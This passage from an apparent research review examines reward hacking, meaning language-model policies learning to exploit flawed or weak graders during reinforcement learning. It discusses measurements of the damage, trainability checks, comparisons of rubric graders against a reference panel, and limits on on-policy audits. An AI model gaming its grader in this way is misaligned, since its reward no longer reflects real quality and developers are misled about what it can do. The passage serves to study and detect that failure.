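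Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the control's final true score minus that of the policy trained against the flawed grader. When they repeated the experiment with other software and models, the flawed grader did some damage in all ten comparisons, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. The smallest damage, 0.017 ± 0.039, came from a policy that started out weak. Doubling the training steps did not reveal any harm. But when that policy had more supervised training before reinforcement learning, the damage was 0.087 ± 0.031. The grader was the same each time, so developers who tested it only with the weaker policy would have thought it harmless.

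The researchers next tried training on 14 sets of real, public access rules, but it failed. They first fine-tuned the policy on explanations written from a template. The policy collapsed to one fixed text per prompt (60 distinct texts in 144 rows), which left nothing to learn from. They then varied the wording of the training explanations, but the policy already solved the task so well that 124 of 150 steps still had no learning signal.

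For the third attempt, they dropped the fine-tuning and added a trainability check. The check required an average first-step reward below 0.8 and fewer than 60 steps without a signal in the control trained on the true reward. The run failed both conditions, at 0.889 and 85. The four flawed graders did between 0.008 and 0.033 of damage, none of it distinguishable from zero.

Arunkumar and colleagues did not count these results as a measurement of damage because the check had failed. The grader that ignores irrelevant features was flawed. In a test before training, it had preferred the worse of two explanations in 16.5% of comparisons, with ties counted as half, but the policies had too little signal to learn to exploit it. Without the check, someone might have concluded that all four graders were harmless on real rules.

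*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run that similarly wasted 156 steps on a task the model never solved. The reward stayed flat because the gradient was zero throughout. The paper's checklist for new runs now includes making sure that outputs in the same group can earn different rewards.

Such checks catch only a complete loss of signal. Arunkumar and colleagues also abort a run at the start if the policy produces only one distinct text per group, and stop a run after 25 identical groups in a row. A policy that alternates between one good answer and one bad one would pass, even though it tests the grader on only two kinds of output.

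### A strong grader and a reference panel

Some graders look robust at least partly because they are better. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions against language models that grade each answer on a rubric, or list of criteria. They compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 iterations, they identified the criteria the grader had newly begun to credit and measured the weighted share that all three models on their reference panel rejected.

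| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, first checkpoint | 39% | 63% |
| Weak grader, end of training | 65% | 75% |
| Strong grader, throughout | 15–21% | 19–28% |

With the strong grader, training reward and the panel's reward rose together, and the share of rejected credits showed no upward trend. With the weak grader, training reward kept rising after the panel's reward leveled off.

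Part of this difference must come from the graders. Mahmoud and colleagues had both graders score the same answers from the untrained policy. Judged against the panel's majority, the strong grader wrongly credited 4.8% of medical criteria and 5.5% of scientific ones, while the weak grader wrongly credited 10.3% and 19.8%. Because the answers were the same, policy narrowing cannot explain this gap.

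The steady rate during training is harder to interpret, because at each checkpoint the panel judged only what the current policy wrote. The strong grader may have resisted everything that training could produce, or the policy trained against it may not have reached outputs that would fool it more often. The policies trained against the weak grader could help settle this, because they had learned to satisfy a grader with similar faults. Both graders mistakenly credited answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required content unstated or matched only the general topic. The proportions were nearly the same, although the weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes. A demanding test that needs no new training would be to score the weak grader's final policy with the strong grader and compare the verdicts with the panel's.

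Each combination of grader and subject had only one training run. The panel applied the same rubric as the graders and may miss the same flaws. On medical questions, judges with the rubric preferred the policy trained against the strong grader to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, while the same judge models without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. So a grader can agree closely with a reference panel and still reward worse answers if both follow a rubric that leaves out much of what makes an answer good.

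Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no panel. It compares the probability the policy assigns to its own answers with and without the rubric in the prompt, and it closely tracked the panel's reward in all four main runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). This result is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues, which rules out a guarantee for every possible set of gold labels but allows a signal to work on particular tasks. Testing whether this signal works on a new task still requires trusted labels.

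### Whether a grader must be right where its policy never goes

These experiments require labels and computing time, and a developer could object that most of them are unnecessary. On this view, the purpose of a grader is to train a policy, so if it correctly judges everything that policy writes, how it would have judged other outputs does not matter.

The objection is correct for a finished run if the developers discard the grader and use the policy only on similar prompts. McKinney and colleagues accept this for a policy that only has to work passably in its training environment. They add that such a method has learned a policy but not really a reward function.

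*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that language-model training is robust to erroneous rewards, based on a comparison of 12 graders on medical questions with three sizes of Qwen3 policy. The policies were evaluated at step 99, so the results support using an imperfect grader for a run of that length, but they don't show that the grader is sound.

Longer training weakens the objection because the grader's scores influence which outputs the policy produces next. In the study by Huang and colleagues, exploitation began only after about 450 iterations, so a check at iteration 400 would have found little wrong. An on-policy audit covers only the outputs produced so far, and the policy may produce different ones over the next thousand steps.

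An inequality that Moya and colleagues use for drift from a reference policy limits how far the error rate can move after a clean audit. The error rates of two policies on the same prompts, with the same grader, can differ by at most

√(K / 2),

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, taken over complete outputs and averaged over prompts. A K of 0.0002 allows the error rate to change by 1 percentage point, and a K of 0.02 allows 10. From 2 upward, the bound permits any change at all. Developers can therefore rely on an audit for a short continuation of the run, but they need to repeat it as the policy moves.

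Results from reused graders refute the objection more directly. In McKinney and colleagues' experiments, the reward models had worked well for training their first agents, but some failed when used to train a new agent in the same environment. The same risk arises when developers restart a run from an earlier checkpoint or use a grader to filter another model's training data.

Using a grader with a different base model adds a further risk. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduces a benchmark for reward models and compares their scores with the performance of policies trained using them. Among reward models with at least decent scores, most trained policies did about equally well. But even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy on standard tests when they were built from a different base model than the policy. Results also dropped when the reward model had been trained on a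 different mix of prompts. These tests measured the policy's final performance, so the failures may reflect poor guidance from the reward model as well as errors it accepted. Either way, a grader's record with one model is a poor basis for trusting it with another.
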